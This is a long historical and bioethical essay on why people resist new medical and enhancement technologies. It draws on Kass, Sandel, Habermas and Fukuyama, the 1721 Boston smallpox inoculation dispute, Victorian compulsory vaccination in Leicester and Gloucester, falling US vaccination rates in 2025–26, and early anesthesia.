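If resistance carries information, familiarity should matter less than it would if resistance simply faded with time. People would still organize against a common, effective, century-old treatment if the state forced it on them. The Victorian movement against compulsory vaccination offers a direct test. It would count against the view that resistance carries information if people went on objecting to something that was voluntary, cheap and supplied by doctors they trusted, because their objection would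 probably be a moral one that none of these remedies could meet.

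## The view that enhancement differs from medicine

Some critics of enhancement have moral objections of this kind. They would object to a memory drug or an embryo score even if it were safe, cheap and freely chosen, so they see little to learn from how people came to accept ether or heart transplants. The best-known versions date from the early 2000s. Kass then chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was a member, and Sandel wrote a working paper for it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a separate case in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003).

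### Repugnance and human dignity

Kass first used his argument from repugnance against cloning, after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. He began with acts such as father-daughter incest and eating human flesh. He said that no argument fully matches the horror people feel at these acts, yet nobody distrusts the horror for that reason. He concluded that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that people cannot put into words. He therefore took widespread revulsion at cloning as evidence that cloning is wrong, and held that anyone who called the revulsion timidity or superstition had to prove it.

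Kass expected the same habituation that Haldane described, but he feared it, so he thought growing acceptance can be a bad sign. He quoted Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov: "man gets used to everything—the beast!" He thought that films, cartoons and jokes had already made people less resistant to the idea of cloning.

The weak point in Kass's argument is the phrase "in crucial cases". He granted that some old repugnances were mistaken, and people can't tell from the feeling alone whether it is wise or foolish. They need reasons to tell the difference, and once they have those reasons, the repugnance adds little.

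In a later lecture, *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) tried to supply such reasons. He took safety, fairness and coercion seriously but thought none of them explained the deepest unease. He wrote that worrying mainly about unequal access to enhancement is like complaining, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" He objected to how many enhancements work. People who face what frightens them can see how this makes them braver, and people cheered by a friend's arrival know why they are cheerful. A drug can produce the same cheerfulness, but the person taking it plays no part in the change and can't understand it in human terms. Kass feared that people's moods and achievements would stop being their own. He thought medicine was different because it helps the body heal itself.

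This does mark a difference from anesthesia. A patient under ether is also passive, but being unconscious during surgery does not replace anything the patient ought to be doing.

Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replied that human nature is a poor guide to what is good, since it includes susceptibility to disease and a capacity for murder and genocide. Kass had warned of a future like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but Bostrom pointed out that the novel's rulers deliberately stunt most people's minds, the reverse of enhancement. He also distinguished two meanings of dignity, a right to basic respect and a kind of personal excellence, and saw no reason why enhanced people should lack either.

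Kass's own exceptions narrow his argument further. He saw no cheating in a drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand, because the surgeon still performs the operation. His argument therefore counts against pills that replace effort or feeling, but not against enhancement in general. It hardly applies to embryo selection, since a child selected for intelligence would still have to learn arithmetic.

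### Giftedness and mastery

Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, objected to the "drive to mastery" behind enhancement, the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit human purposes. He too rejected the usual objections. He dismissed the complaint that enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage because athletes already differ in their genetic luck, and the complaint that designed children would not choose their own genes because no child does.

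Sandel argues that talents are largely gifts that people did little to earn. Remembering this keeps people humble, spares them blame for what they could not choose, and gives the successful a reason to share with the unlucky. He thinks people who design their children or themselves will tend to forget it. Because his objection is to this attitude, making the technology safe and available to everyone would not resolve it.

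A coach can now blame a basketball player for being out of position, and with enhancement might one day blame him for being too short. Sandel reported that on some teams, players who took the field without amphetamines already faced criticism for "playing naked". He used insurance to explain the point about sharing. People pool their risks because they don't know who will fall ill, and if they could find out from genetic tests, the healthy would leave the pool. Sandel thought genetic control could weaken the sense of shared luck in a similar way, though he admitted this was more speculative.

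Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, answered that Sandel confuses mastery with willfulness. Parents who try to make a child healthier are serving a standard of good that they did not invent, so they do recognize something beyond their own will. Leaving an outcome to chance when one could improve it suggests that the outcome does not matter much. And a government that banned a technology to keep births unpredictable would itself be exercising control. Kahane suspected that humility toward nature makes sense only if somebody gave the gift, although Sandel said that his view did not depend on religion. Kass, who sympathized with Sandel, noted that nature's gifts include smallpox and malaria, so people can't decide from gratitude alone which gifts to refuse.

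Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, asked whether a desire for mastery motivates enhancement and, if so, whether that motive could make enhancement impermissible. It might not, since a surgeon who operates out of vanity may still be right to operate.

On sharing, John Danaher, a lecturer in law, agreed that solidarity is valuable but warned against overestimating it. A simpler answer is that children whose parents chose their genes would have done nothing to earn them, so they would have the same reason as anyone else to share. This does not answer Sandel's point about blame, which is the part of his argument that best withstands the replies. If screening becomes cheap and reliable, other people could hold parents responsible for an illness that used to be bad luck.

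### Designing another person

Habermas objected to the power that one person would have over another. His argument, as Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, explains it, has roughly three premises:

1. People can see themselves as the authors of their own lives, and as the equals of everyone else, only if nobody chose their genetic makeup.
2. Parents who enhance an embryo fix their own intentions in the child's body. Children can argue with their upbringing and reject some of it, but they can't argue with their genes.
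3. Parents who prevent a disease can presume that the child would have agreed. Parents who choose a talent cannot.

Habermas concluded that society should refrain from genetic enhancement but not from genetic therapy. The concern behind this conclusion does not arise for an adult who asks for ether or the pill. Vaccinating a baby does raise it, but under the third premise the parents may go ahead.

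Many critics have replied that Habermas exaggerates the influence of genes, because upbringing and accident also shape a personality and parents could not program one if they tried. Bostrom added that a woman whose parents selected her genes has as much choice in life as if her genes had been left to chance, and perhaps more if the selection improved her health or self-control. He also recalled predictions from the 1970s, which proved entirely false, that IVF children would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned how they were conceived. That failure is a good reason to be wary of new predictions, but the first IVF parents wanted a child of any kind, so their children had no specification to live up to.

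Wienmeister defends Habermas by reading him as asking how people want to understand themselves, not as making a prediction about genes. On that reading, it does not matter how much any gene determines. This answers the biologists' objections, but it also makes the dispute harder to settle, because a critic can say that she herself would feel no less free. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) reviews 20 years of criticism and concludes that his argument from autonomy still holds promise.

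The argument applies most directly to germline editing. It applies less directly to embryo selection, because chance produces every embryo and the parents only choose among them, although the child may still feel burdened by their hopes. An adult who buys a brain implant is not designing anyone else.

### Equality and a shared human nature

In 2004 *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals to name the world's most dangerous idea. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, chose the movement that wants to free people from their biological limits. He argued that equal rights rest on a belief that all people share a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin color, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. If they succeed, the enhanced may claim greater rights than the people left behind, many of whom would live in poor countries.

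Fukuyama's second argument does not depend on rights. He argued that human traits are linked, so that people who never felt jealousy would also never feel love, and people without aggression could not defend themselves. In his view, nobody can foresee what else will change when a scientist alters one trait. Critics need this kind of reason to answer the reversal test, but it requires evidence for each trait, and Fukuyama offered none.

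Bostrom used history to answer the argument about rights. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who are not white, without taking it from anyone else, and they could extend it again. Equal rights have never required equal abilities. The tallest 90 percent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent this. He also expected a continuum of people with different modifications instead of two species.

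Fukuyama could reply that Bostrom makes those extensions sound easy. In Fukuyama's account, the most serious political fights in American history were about who counted as fully human. Bostrom shows that a society can keep people equal while their abilities diverge, but not that it will. Fukuyama and Bostrom disagree largely about how far to trust institutions. Their disagreement is more urgent for radical changes than for embryo screening, which picks among embryos that ordinary reproduction could have produced.

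### Where therapy ends

Sandel and Habermas both rely on a line between therapy and enhancement. Kass called that line useful shorthand but inadequate for moral judgment, and his example was growth hormone. A doctor who gives it to a child with a genetic disorder is treating a disease. If she also gives it to healthy short children until they reach the average height, the average rises, and the children who are now the shortest have the same claim to treatment. According to Sandel, 40 percent of prescriptions for the hormone in 1996 were for unapproved uses. The FDA later approved it for healthy children expected to be among the shortest 1 percent of adults.

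Sandel counts preventing illness as medicine, so vaccination seems easy to classify. But a genetic change might protect a healthy child just as a vaccine does. If all prevention is medicine, then so is editing an embryo to resist infection, or choosing one with a low risk of heart disease. Anyone who defends the line between medicine and enhancement by excluding genetic prevention needs to explain why the means matter so much.

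Contraception is a harder case for people who distinguish enhancement from medicine, because the pill stops a healthy organ from doing what it normally does. Sandel wrote that healing permits a child's natural capacities to flourish, and by that standard the pill is not healing. Kahane points out that birth control is a form of control. Kass was at least consistent, since he complained that people justify contraception by saying that every child should be a wanted child, and predicted that parents would sooner or later accept only children who met their wants. One can resist his prediction by separating the decision to have a child from the decision about what the child will be like, which is a sensible distinction but has nothing to do with disease.

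The same drug for low mood can be a treatment for one person and an enhancement for another. Kass accepted Prozac for psychotic depression but worried about its use to brighten an ordinary temperament, while conceding that mental health is hard to tell apart from contentment. Two people, one with a diagnosis and one without, might take the same drug and feel the same lift. Neither understands from the inside how it works, so Kass's complaint about passive, unintelligible change applies to both. If the drug is acceptable for the person with the diagnosis, that must be because relieving an illness outweighs the complaint.

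Being ill still makes a moral difference. Sick people have more to gain from a risky treatment, so regulators can reasonably demand more safety from a drug meant for healthy people. Parents can also be more confident that a child would want to avoid a serious disease than that the child would want to be tall. And height is partly a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on others having less of it. If every parent bought growth hormone for their children, the children would gain little advantage over one another, whereas one family's vaccinations can protect the neighbors.

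These are differences of degree, and they don't all match the line between medicine and enhancement. A better memory, for example, may be worth having even if everyone has one. *Enhancement and human nature* (2009) sensibly concludes that "enhancement" covers too many things for any general case for or against it to be plausible. Medical precedents can't be ruled out just because they are medical, but they are less useful for positional goods or for choosing another person's traits.

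### Eugenics as the rival precedent

Critics prefer eugenics as the precedent for choosing another person's traits. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually had one. Legislators aimed these laws mainly at people in asylums and prisons, especially those officials classed as "feebleminded". The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one. By the 1970s surgeons had sterilized more than 60,000 people under the state laws, about a third of them in California. Germany drew on the American example for its own sterilization law of 1933.

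Embryo selection resembles eugenics because both try to influence which people will be born and what they will be like, though parents who select an embryo for a high predicted IQ do so on a small scale. Both also rank lives by inherited traits, with intelligence near the top of the list. Ether, by contrast, relieves the pain of the person who inhales it.

Defenders of enhancement answer that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer argued in 1969 that a new eugenics would be voluntary, and more humane because it would improve the unfit instead of culling them. Some philosophers later defended a "liberal eugenics", in which the state stays neutral and parents choose. Sandel replied that "removing the coercion does not vindicate eugenics", and compared two sperm banks. Robert Graham opened one in 1980 to improve humanity's "germ plasm" with sperm from Nobel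 laureates. California Cryobank has no such mission, but it accepts fewer than 5 percent of the men who apply, and its ideal donor is six feet tall with a college degree because that is what customers want. Sandel thought that anyone troubled by Graham's bank should be equally troubled by California Cryobank.

His comparison will not persuade someone who is not troubled by either. It also leaves out the worst harm, which was that the 60,000 Americans lost the ability to have children, usually permanently. Customers of sperm banks and embryo-screening companies don't do that to anyone. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from the same history, that governments should stay out of reproductive choices, including enhancement.

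But pressure can exist without a law. Kass expected that what is permitted and widely used may become mandatory, and that parents who did not give their child a memory drug could come to look neglectful. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, describes how Nucleus advertised in the New York subway in the fall of 2025 with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby", and argues that responsible parenting now includes decisions that no parents had to make before. This pressure is a milder harm than forced surgery, but it supports Sandel's point about blame.

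### Other precedents

Moeller and Andres Porras accept that eugenics is relevant to germline editing, but it fits life extension and brain-AI links so poorly that they recommend a much wider range of precedents. Their main example is the medieval effort to prolong life.

In the thirteenth century, scholars wrote treatises with titles like *On Delaying Old Age*. Roger Bacon, a Franciscan friar, thought human life was short partly because bad habits had weakened bodies from one generation to the next. The Bible described people who lived for centuries, so he believed medicine and alchemy could restore some of the lost years. Physicians tended to be more doubtful. Bacon did not hope to escape death, but he wanted a longer life because he thought a healthier body would make the soul wiser, more virtuous and better prepared for God.

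This history poses problems for both opponents and supporters of life extension. Christians who oppose it may be departing from their own tradition. Some modern supporters call aging one of the greatest evils, whereas the medieval Church ranked charity to the sick and poor above a longer life. Moeller and Andres Porras also suggest astrology and divination as precedents for linking the mind to AI, because people once hoped to use them to overcome the mind's limits. Both were scientifically questionable, as some current enhancements might be.

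Medieval alchemists never had a treatment that worked, so their history cannot show how people respond to one that does. It is more useful for judging enhancement than for forecasting its acceptance, because it records reasons for wanting a longer life that are less familiar today. A wider search of history still turns up some eugenic ideas. TORCH's *Report on History, Eugenics and Human Enhancement* describes a talk on a fourteenth-century medical treatise about how politicians could ensure that parents had "good and perfect children".

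### Questions that divide the three views

The people who expect resistance to fade, those who think it carries information, and those who think enhancement is different disagree about matters of fact as well as about ethics. Six questions divide them:

1. Does demonstrated benefit end opposition? Pinker's argument suggests that it usually does. Kass and Sandel would still object to an enhancement that worked perfectly.
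2. Does compulsion create opposition? If it does, a voluntary technology should meet much less of it, as Bauer's account implies. Objections like Sandel's do not depend on compulsion.
3. Do moral objections fade with use? If they do, it also matters whether people found an error in them or merely got used to the practice, as Kass feared.
4. Can institutions secure trust? Bostrom relies on laws to keep unequal people equal, and Juma on bringing the likely losers into the decision. Fukuyama doubts that equality would survive.
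5. Is the record a fair sample? Lists of vindicated treatments leave out eugenic sterilization, which courts and many scientists once approved, and critics who start from eugenics can leave out vaccines.
6. Do the factors that mattered in the past carry over? Even a complete and fair record would be a poor guide if people accepted ether because they could feel it working, and parents have to wait decades to learn whether an embryo score was right.

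## Smallpox inoculation and vaccination: what evidence and compulsion did

The history of smallpox bears on two of these disputes: whether demonstrated benefit ends opposition and whether compulsion creates it. In the 1720s, physicians in Boston and England argued over inoculation, which was voluntary, until some of them counted the deaths. From 1853, the English state required vaccination, a safer operation, for every infant, and the resistance lasted more than 50 years.

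### The Boston experiment of 1721

When smallpox reached Boston in April 1721, the Puritan minister Cotton Mather already knew of a way to make it milder. Onesimus, an enslaved West African man in his household, had told Mather years earlier that he had been inoculated in Africa and that it protected him. Mather then read similar reports from Constantinople in the Royal Society's journal. He urged Boston's physicians to try inoculation, and only Zabdiel Boylston agreed. Boylston began with his young son and two people he held as slaves, none of whom was in a position to refuse.

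Benjamin Colman, another minister, described the procedure in a pamphlet reprinted in the National Humanities Center's *Inoculate for Smallpox?*, a collection of texts from the dispute. Boylston made a skin-deep cut in the arm or leg and applied a piece of lint carrying one small drop of matter from a smallpox patient. A day later he threw the lint away and dressed the cut with a cabbage leaf. The inoculated patient felt well for six to eight days, had a fever and aches for a day or two, and then broke out in pocks.

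The physician William Douglass led the opposition. He complained that Boylston had advertised the operation after trying it on three people, one of whom, the child, had barely survived a violent fever. Boylston had no other smallpox patients, so Douglass doubted that he could manage a bad reaction. Douglass also warned that ulcers and crippled limbs might appear later. Nobody could yet rule these out, because Boylston had operated on his first patients only weeks before. It was reasonable to call inoculation a "sometimes hazardous and always dubious Practice", given what anyone in Boston knew that summer.

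A writer who signed himself "Frank Scammony" asked who would answer for the death if someone caught smallpox from an inoculated neighbor and died. Inoculated people carried real smallpox, so this objection was also sound. Scammony added that epidemics were God's judgment and called for repentance. He also held that a healthy person must not accept a small infection to avoid a larger one, because Jesus said that only the sick need a physician. This is an early version of the distinction between treating the sick and intervening in the healthy.

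Both sides also made false claims. In August Douglass denied that the epidemic was serious, since the town had buried no more people than usual. By early October a house-to-house count found 2,757 people sick and 203 dead. In November an anonymous supporter of inoculation assured readers that nobody had ever died of it and probably nobody would.

Ministers were the main promoters of inoculation and a physician was its main critic, so the dispute was not one of science against religion. One opponent, John Williams, did call inoculation a delusion of the devil and compare it to the Salem witch trials. Mather answered the charge that inoculation defied Providence by arguing that if the house next door were on fire, nobody would tell a man to sit still because God could preserve his house.

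Mather also used the argument from history that Bailey and Pinker now apply to biotechnology. He said people had raised "as loud a Cry" against Jesuits' bark, the source of quinine, which had since saved hundreds of thousands of lives. He was right about the bark, but its success gave Bostonians no evidence about whether inoculation was safe.

### Counting the deaths

In 1722 Thomas Nettleton, a Yorkshire physician, wrote to James Jurin, the secretary of the Royal Society, that the best way to judge inoculation was to compare death rates. Nettleton had records of 3,405 people who caught smallpox naturally, of whom 636 died. He had inoculated 60 people and none had died, whereas about 11 would have died at the natural rate.

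Jurin advertised for more reports. He recorded only whether each patient lived or died, so that nobody could argue about how severe a case had been. In 1726 he published his totals for England, and Boylston, who had come to London at his invitation, published those for Boston. *Zabdiel Boylston's Evaluation of Inoculation Against Smallpox* (2008), a commentary in the James Lind Library, gives both sets of counts:

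| | Deaths from natural smallpox | Deaths after inoculation | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 844 of 5,759 (14.7%) | 6 of 282 (2.1%) | 6.9 |
| England | 2,848 of 22,151 (12.9%) | 13 of 624 (2.1%) | 6.2 |

The ratios here come directly from the counts. The commentary gives a ratio of 8 for England in one place and for Boston in another, but the counts don't support it for either.

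Critics replied that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, so the inoculated were healthier to begin with. Boylston may have had this complaint in mind when he put "all sorts of persons" in the title of his book. Such selection probably made inoculation look safer than it was, but it could explain all of the difference in Boston only if the inoculated would have been almost seven times less likely than other patients to die of natural smallpox. Another bias made inoculation look more dangerous than it was. Mather reported that five or six of the first 60 or so patients had already caught smallpox when Boylston operated, and that one of them died.

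A different problem is that the comparison includes only people who got smallpox, and someone who refused inoculation might never catch it. Let *p* be the chance of catching it. On the Boston figures, the risk of dying was about 0.147*p* for a person who refused and 0.021 for a person who accepted, so inoculation was the safer choice only if

*p* > 0.021 / 0.147 ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. When smallpox entered a colonial port, up to 60 percent of the people might fall ill. At that level, refusing was about four times as dangerous as accepting. But a farmer in a district that smallpox seldom reached could sensibly decline. Mather's comparison works only if the house next door is already on fire.

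The counts also leave out anyone who caught smallpox from an inoculated person. If all 282 inoculated Bostonians would otherwise have caught it, about 41 would have died instead of six, so inoculation saved at most 35 lives. About 240 extra infections among their neighbors would have canceled that benefit. That many extra cases are unlikely during an epidemic, when most of the neighbors were already exposed. But a single inoculated visitor could have started an outbreak in a town free of smallpox.

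Smallpox returned to Boston in 1730. Boylston reissued his book, and several of the town's doctors now offered inoculation, including Douglass. By mid-century the Royal College of Physicians had endorsed it. Evidence therefore seems to have brought professional endorsement within a decade, even from the leading critic. But the new epidemic must have helped, because it raised *p* for everyone in town. Physicians in Philadelphia and Charleston also took up inoculation during epidemics, in 1735 and 1738.

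### Compulsory vaccination and the revolt in Leicester

Jenner's vaccination resolved Scammony's question about the neighbors, since cowpox cannot give anyone smallpox. It also reversed the argument about third parties, because an unvaccinated child was now the one who could endanger others. This gave the state a reason to require vaccination.

Parliament made vaccination free in 1840. The Vaccination Act of 1853 required parents to have babies vaccinated in their first three months. An 1867 Act provided for stricter prosecution and fines, and an 1871 Act required local authorities to appoint vaccination officers to find parents who had not complied. People had criticized vaccination since Jenner's day, but Newsom Kerr (2025), in *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’*, finds that an organized popular movement took hold only after the 1853 Act.

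Leicester was the stronghold of the anti-vaccination movement. The BBC's *The anti-vaccination movement that gripped Victorian England* reports that prosecutions there rose from two in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881 and roughly 3,000 in 1884. One of the accused, George Bamford, told magistrates that he had vaccinated his three eldest children and that one had died. For refusing to vaccinate the fourth, he had to pay ten shillings, half an average week's wages, or spend seven days in prison. Such cases won the movement sympathy and new members.

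In February 1885 the radical MP James Allanson Picton told the House of Commons, according to Hansard, that more than 4,000 Leicester parents faced prosecution. The government replied that it had no evidence of a general rise in resistance. That year at least 80,000 people gathered in Leicester and watched protesters hang Jenner in effigy.

Some complaints about vaccination were justified. Cowpox material varied in quality, and clumsy vaccinators sometimes passed on syphilis or other infections. Doctors also took decades to recognize that the protection wears off. Many thought it beneath them to argue with the public. Jurin had spent several years on statistics about inoculation, but a professor at the Army Medical School found it "almost an insult to human understanding" to have to prove with statistics that vaccination worked.

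Leicester also had an alternative. From 1877 the city required people to report smallpox, isolated patients, quarantined their families and disinfected or burned their belongings. Physicians predicted a disastrous epidemic among the city's unvaccinated children. When smallpox came in 1892–94, 21 people in Leicester died. The city had 20.5 cases per 10,000 people, compared with 144 per 10,000 in well-vaccinated Sheffield.

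The comparison behind the objectors' claim of victory is selective. London, where vaccination was widespread, had 5.5 cases per 10,000, while poorly vaccinated Dewsbury and Gloucester had 339 and 501. More than two-thirds of Leicester's cases were in children under ten. Leicester's method also relied on vaccinated hospital staff to nurse the patients. Its experience shows that reporting and isolation could achieve much of what officials credited to vaccination alone, at least in a city of that size, but it does not show that vaccination was useless.

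### What happened when the law relaxed

By the 1890s some defenders of vaccination thought prosecutions were helping their opponents. A Royal Commission found vaccination safe and effective but advised gentler enforcement. In 1898 Parliament passed a new Act with a conscience clause, which let parents escape the penalties if they persuaded a magistrate that their objection was sincere. Durbach's *Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907* (2002) reports that over 200,000 exemption certificates were issued by the end of that year.

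If compulsion was the main reason parents refused, vaccination should have recovered once they could opt out. Newsom Kerr reports that it did at first, with successful vaccinations rising modestly for a few years after 1898, although many doctors had feared a collapse.

The decline began before the clause. *The Government and Vaccination* (1899), an editorial in the medical journal *The Hospital*, cites government figures showing that the number of children left unvaccinated rose from 136,000 in 1885 to 370,000 in 1898. More than 3.2 million children born in those years missed vaccination, about 14 times the number of exemption certificates. In 1899 parents claimed exemption for only 3.5 percent of births, so the rush for certificates in 1898 probably came largely from families who had been refusing vaccination for years.

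But the rise after 1898 is weak evidence against compulsion, because the government was also distributing a purer vaccine, preserved in glycerin, and demand for it was growing quickly. *Progress in State Medicine* (1903), another article in The Hospital, reports that the physician Sir Michael Foster blamed much of the public's objection on bad material and careless work. A better vaccine could have produced the same modest rise without any change in the law.

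Vaccination also remained compulsory for anyone who did not go to court. Most applicants were working-class, many were women, and magistrates could turn them away if they doubted that the objection was conscientious. An indifferent parent might well have found vaccination less trouble than applying. Francis Bond, a medical officer, had campaigned for the clause in the hope of depriving the movement of its martyrs while keeping the pressure on everyone else.

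An Act of 1907 removed most of that pressure by letting parents sign a declaration instead of appearing before a magistrate. By Durbach's figures, exemptions rose from 57,675 in 1907 to 162,799 in 1908 and eventually reached a quarter of all births. Infant vaccination fell from about 70 percent to 50 percent by 1912, and to 45 percent in the 1920s. If compulsion had been the main cause of refusal, relaxing it should have raised the vaccination rate.

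But the organized movement did shrink. After 1907 the National Anti-Vaccination League received fewer donations and its members lost energy. One of its opponents joked that it was "suffering from the want of persecution". Compulsion seems to have caused the marches, the martyrs and the election campaigns, but it was not the only reason that parents left their children unvaccinated. Many were indifferent and, without legal pressure, did not have their children vaccinated.

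Leicester's returns for 1899 and early 1900 suggest the same. The government told Parliament that 388 of the children born there over 18 months had been vaccinated and 534 had exemption certificates (Hansard, 1901). Leicester had 2,281 births in half of 1883, so most parents had evidently neither vaccinated their children nor obtained a certificate. They did not need to claim a right of conscience because the city had largely stopped enforcing the law.

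Charles Killick Millard, Leicester's medical officer, nevertheless blamed the hostility mainly on state compulsion and the arrogance of his own profession. He was well placed to know. His explanation fits Leicester in 1885 but fits the country less well after 1907, when vaccination kept falling even though there was hardly anyone left to protest against.

### Glasgow and Gloucester under threat

A smallpox outbreak could change people's minds about vaccination faster than the law did. Between April and December 1900, Glasgow had more than 400 cases, yet only 8,001 people over the age of ten chose to be revaccinated, about 1 percent of the population. In 1901 the disease spread rapidly, and revaccinations rose to more than 400,000, over half the city's population. *Progress in State Medicine* summarizes the account of the Scottish physician John McVail, who reported that none of the revaccinated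 people caught smallpox. Between April 1900 and May 1902, there were 2,255 cases among people who had not been revaccinated.

No law required revaccination, so fear of a visible danger persuaded people where prosecutions in Leicester had failed. However, Scotland had less organized opposition than England, and most of those who came forward had presumably accepted vaccination before. Glasgow therefore shows that a threat can overcome indifference, but it is weaker evidence about committed objectors.

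Gloucester is a better test of them. Its authorities stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85 percent of the city's children were unvaccinated. In 1896 smallpox infected at least 1,981 people and killed 434. The authorities voted to resume enforcement, and volunteers and doctors went door to door, performing nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months in a city of 42,000. Bond, who led the campaign, said he could not recall such a rapid conversion outside religion.

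But at the next election, opponents of vaccination won every contested seat on the city council and the board that enforced the law, and the city soon dropped enforcement again. People who had lined up for vaccination during an epidemic, including some who had lost children, let the practice lapse within a generation. The share of infants left unvaccinated reached 45 percent in 1909 and more than 80 percent in the 1920s.

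McVail concluded that voluntary vaccination comes too late, since people wait until an epidemic is under way. He wanted a law to compel revaccination, like the one that had all but ended smallpox epidemics in Germany. Yet smallpox also faded in England after compulsion had collapsed. The strains that arrived in the early twentieth century were mild, and people still came forward for vaccination when an outbreak threatened. As Newsom Kerr puts it, one might say "that England got lucky". The disaster that officials predicted did not happen, but parents in 1907 could not have known that the next strains would be mild.

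### American vaccination in 2025 and 2026

Wide acceptance of vaccination can weaken even after generations of use, as it has in the United States. Every state requires vaccination for school, and before the COVID-19 pandemic 95 percent of kindergartners had received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, a level at which a single infection is unlikely to start an outbreak. By the 2025–26 school year coverage had fallen to 92.4 percent, according to the Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again* (2026), and KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) found that more than three-quarters of states were below 95 percent.

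Parents obtained exemptions for a record 4.2 percent of kindergartners, about 155,000 children. Medical exemptions have stayed near 0.2 percent for a decade, so nearly all the growth comes from religious and other nonmedical objections. But 7.6 percent of kindergartners lacked the required MMR doses, which means at least 3.4 percent had neither the full doses nor an exemption. As in Edwardian England, declared objectors account for only part of the shortfall in vaccination.

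Connecticut, which abolished its religious exemption in 2021, had exemptions for fewer than 0.5 percent of kindergartners, while Idaho, where parents can opt out easily, had them for 17.5 percent. Parents in the two states differ in other ways too, but the contrast is consistent with what happened in England after 1907.

A drop in vaccination coverage of less than three percentage points helped measles return because unvaccinated children are concentrated in particular places. By mid-November 2026, the United States had recorded more than 5,400 cases and ten deaths that year, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). On November 17, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. A country loses this status when one strain has circulated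 without interruption for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

James Campbell of the American Academy of Pediatrics blamed the fall in vaccination mainly on confusion over federal recommendations. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime leader of the antivaccine movement, became health secretary in February 2025. In January 2026 the government cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, and in March a federal judge blocked the change. On August 10 President Trump signed an executive order that called for fewer childhood vaccines and urged states to reconsider their school requirements. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) quotes legal and medical experts who expect the order to have little legal force but fear that it will discourage parents.

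Campbell's explanation is incomplete. The exemption rate has set a record four years in a row, so it was already rising before Kennedy took office. Resentment of the COVID-19 mandates may have contributed. Federal officials have probably added to existing distrust.

Florida has gone furthest toward ending compulsion. In May 2026 Republicans in the state House obstructed Governor Ron DeSantis's attempt to repeal childhood vaccine requirements by statute (Techdirt, *FL House GOP Roadblocks DeSantis’ Childhood Vaccine Requirements Repeal*, 2026). In August the health department proposed a rule that would stop requiring vaccines against hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib and pneumococcal disease, but would keep the measles requirement (Sheridan, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*, 2026). The rule would also extend religious exemptions to moral and ethical beliefs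 (CBS News, *Florida continues push to repeal four required vaccines for public, private schools*). That would make Florida's exemption resemble the English conscience clause. In October a legal petition held up the plan (Pedersen, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*, 2026).

Acceptance has therefore weakened unevenly. Pediatricians still endorse the vaccines, every state requires them, and more than nine in ten children get the MMR shots. Political support has changed most. The national government in Victorian England defended vaccination against a popular movement, but a leader of such a movement now runs the US health department.

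It is not yet clear whether measles will send parents back to the clinics, as smallpox did in Glasgow. Most children who started kindergarten in 2025 had received or missed their shots before the worst of the outbreak. Measles is also less frightening than smallpox. It killed about one in 540 Americans with recorded cases in 2026, while smallpox killed one in seven Bostonians who caught it in 1721.

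### The factors behind acceptance and refusal

Visible benefit is the best supported of the eight factors. Vaccination prevents illness rather than treating it, so people notice its benefit mainly when the disease is nearby. They accepted inoculation in Boston and revaccination in Glasgow when they could see smallpox around them. A vaccine that has nearly eliminated a disease can lose support because people no longer see what it prevents. This counts against the idea that familiarity steadily reduces resistance.

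Compulsion had a more limited effect than Bauer's account implies. It turned scattered refusal into a mass movement, but it also led indifferent parents to have their children vaccinated, and uptake fell when it ended. Harm to third parties was an argument against inoculation and for vaccination, and it was the main reason governments resorted to compulsion.

Leicester's quarrel with its doctors and the experience of the United States also offer some evidence that trust in the providers mattered, though in both places its effect is hard to separate from those of compulsion and politics. Cost explains little of the resistance, because vaccination was free in England throughout the revolt and people who refused it were fined.

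## Anesthesia: who objected and how fast it spread

Anesthesia spread very quickly in surgery, as we would expect if visible benefit drives acceptance. It spread more slowly in childbirth, although the pain was just as obvious and doctors had the same drugs. As late as 1888, the Wisconsin physician Dodson wrote in *Obstetric Anæsthesia* that its use in labor was "the exception rather than the rule".

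### The years before ether

Humphry Davy suggested nitrous oxide for surgery in 1800, decades before anesthesia arrived. People who blame resistance for the delay rely mainly on this gap, but Zuck (2007), an anesthetist reviewing a history of Victorian anesthesia, explains it more simply. Davy made the suggestion in passing, since his real interest lay elsewhere. In March 1800 the chemist William Allen inhaled the gas at a meeting that the surgeon Astley Cooper attended. Allen felt no pain, but his eyes became fixed, his face turned purple, and he breathed as if he were having a stroke. His alarmed friends ended the experiments. The gas was also too weak for anything longer than pulling a few teeth or lancing an abscess.

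Ether is harder to explain, because doctors already had it and often treated patients with inhaled vapors. Zuck argues that hardly anyone was looking for an anesthetic. Unconsciousness was a sign that a patient might be dying, and few doctors imagined they could safely cause and reverse it. The French surgeon Alfred Velpeau had dismissed the possibility of painless surgery. This lack of imagination may have left patients in avoidable pain for decades, but it wasn't resistance, because nobody was offering anesthesia yet.

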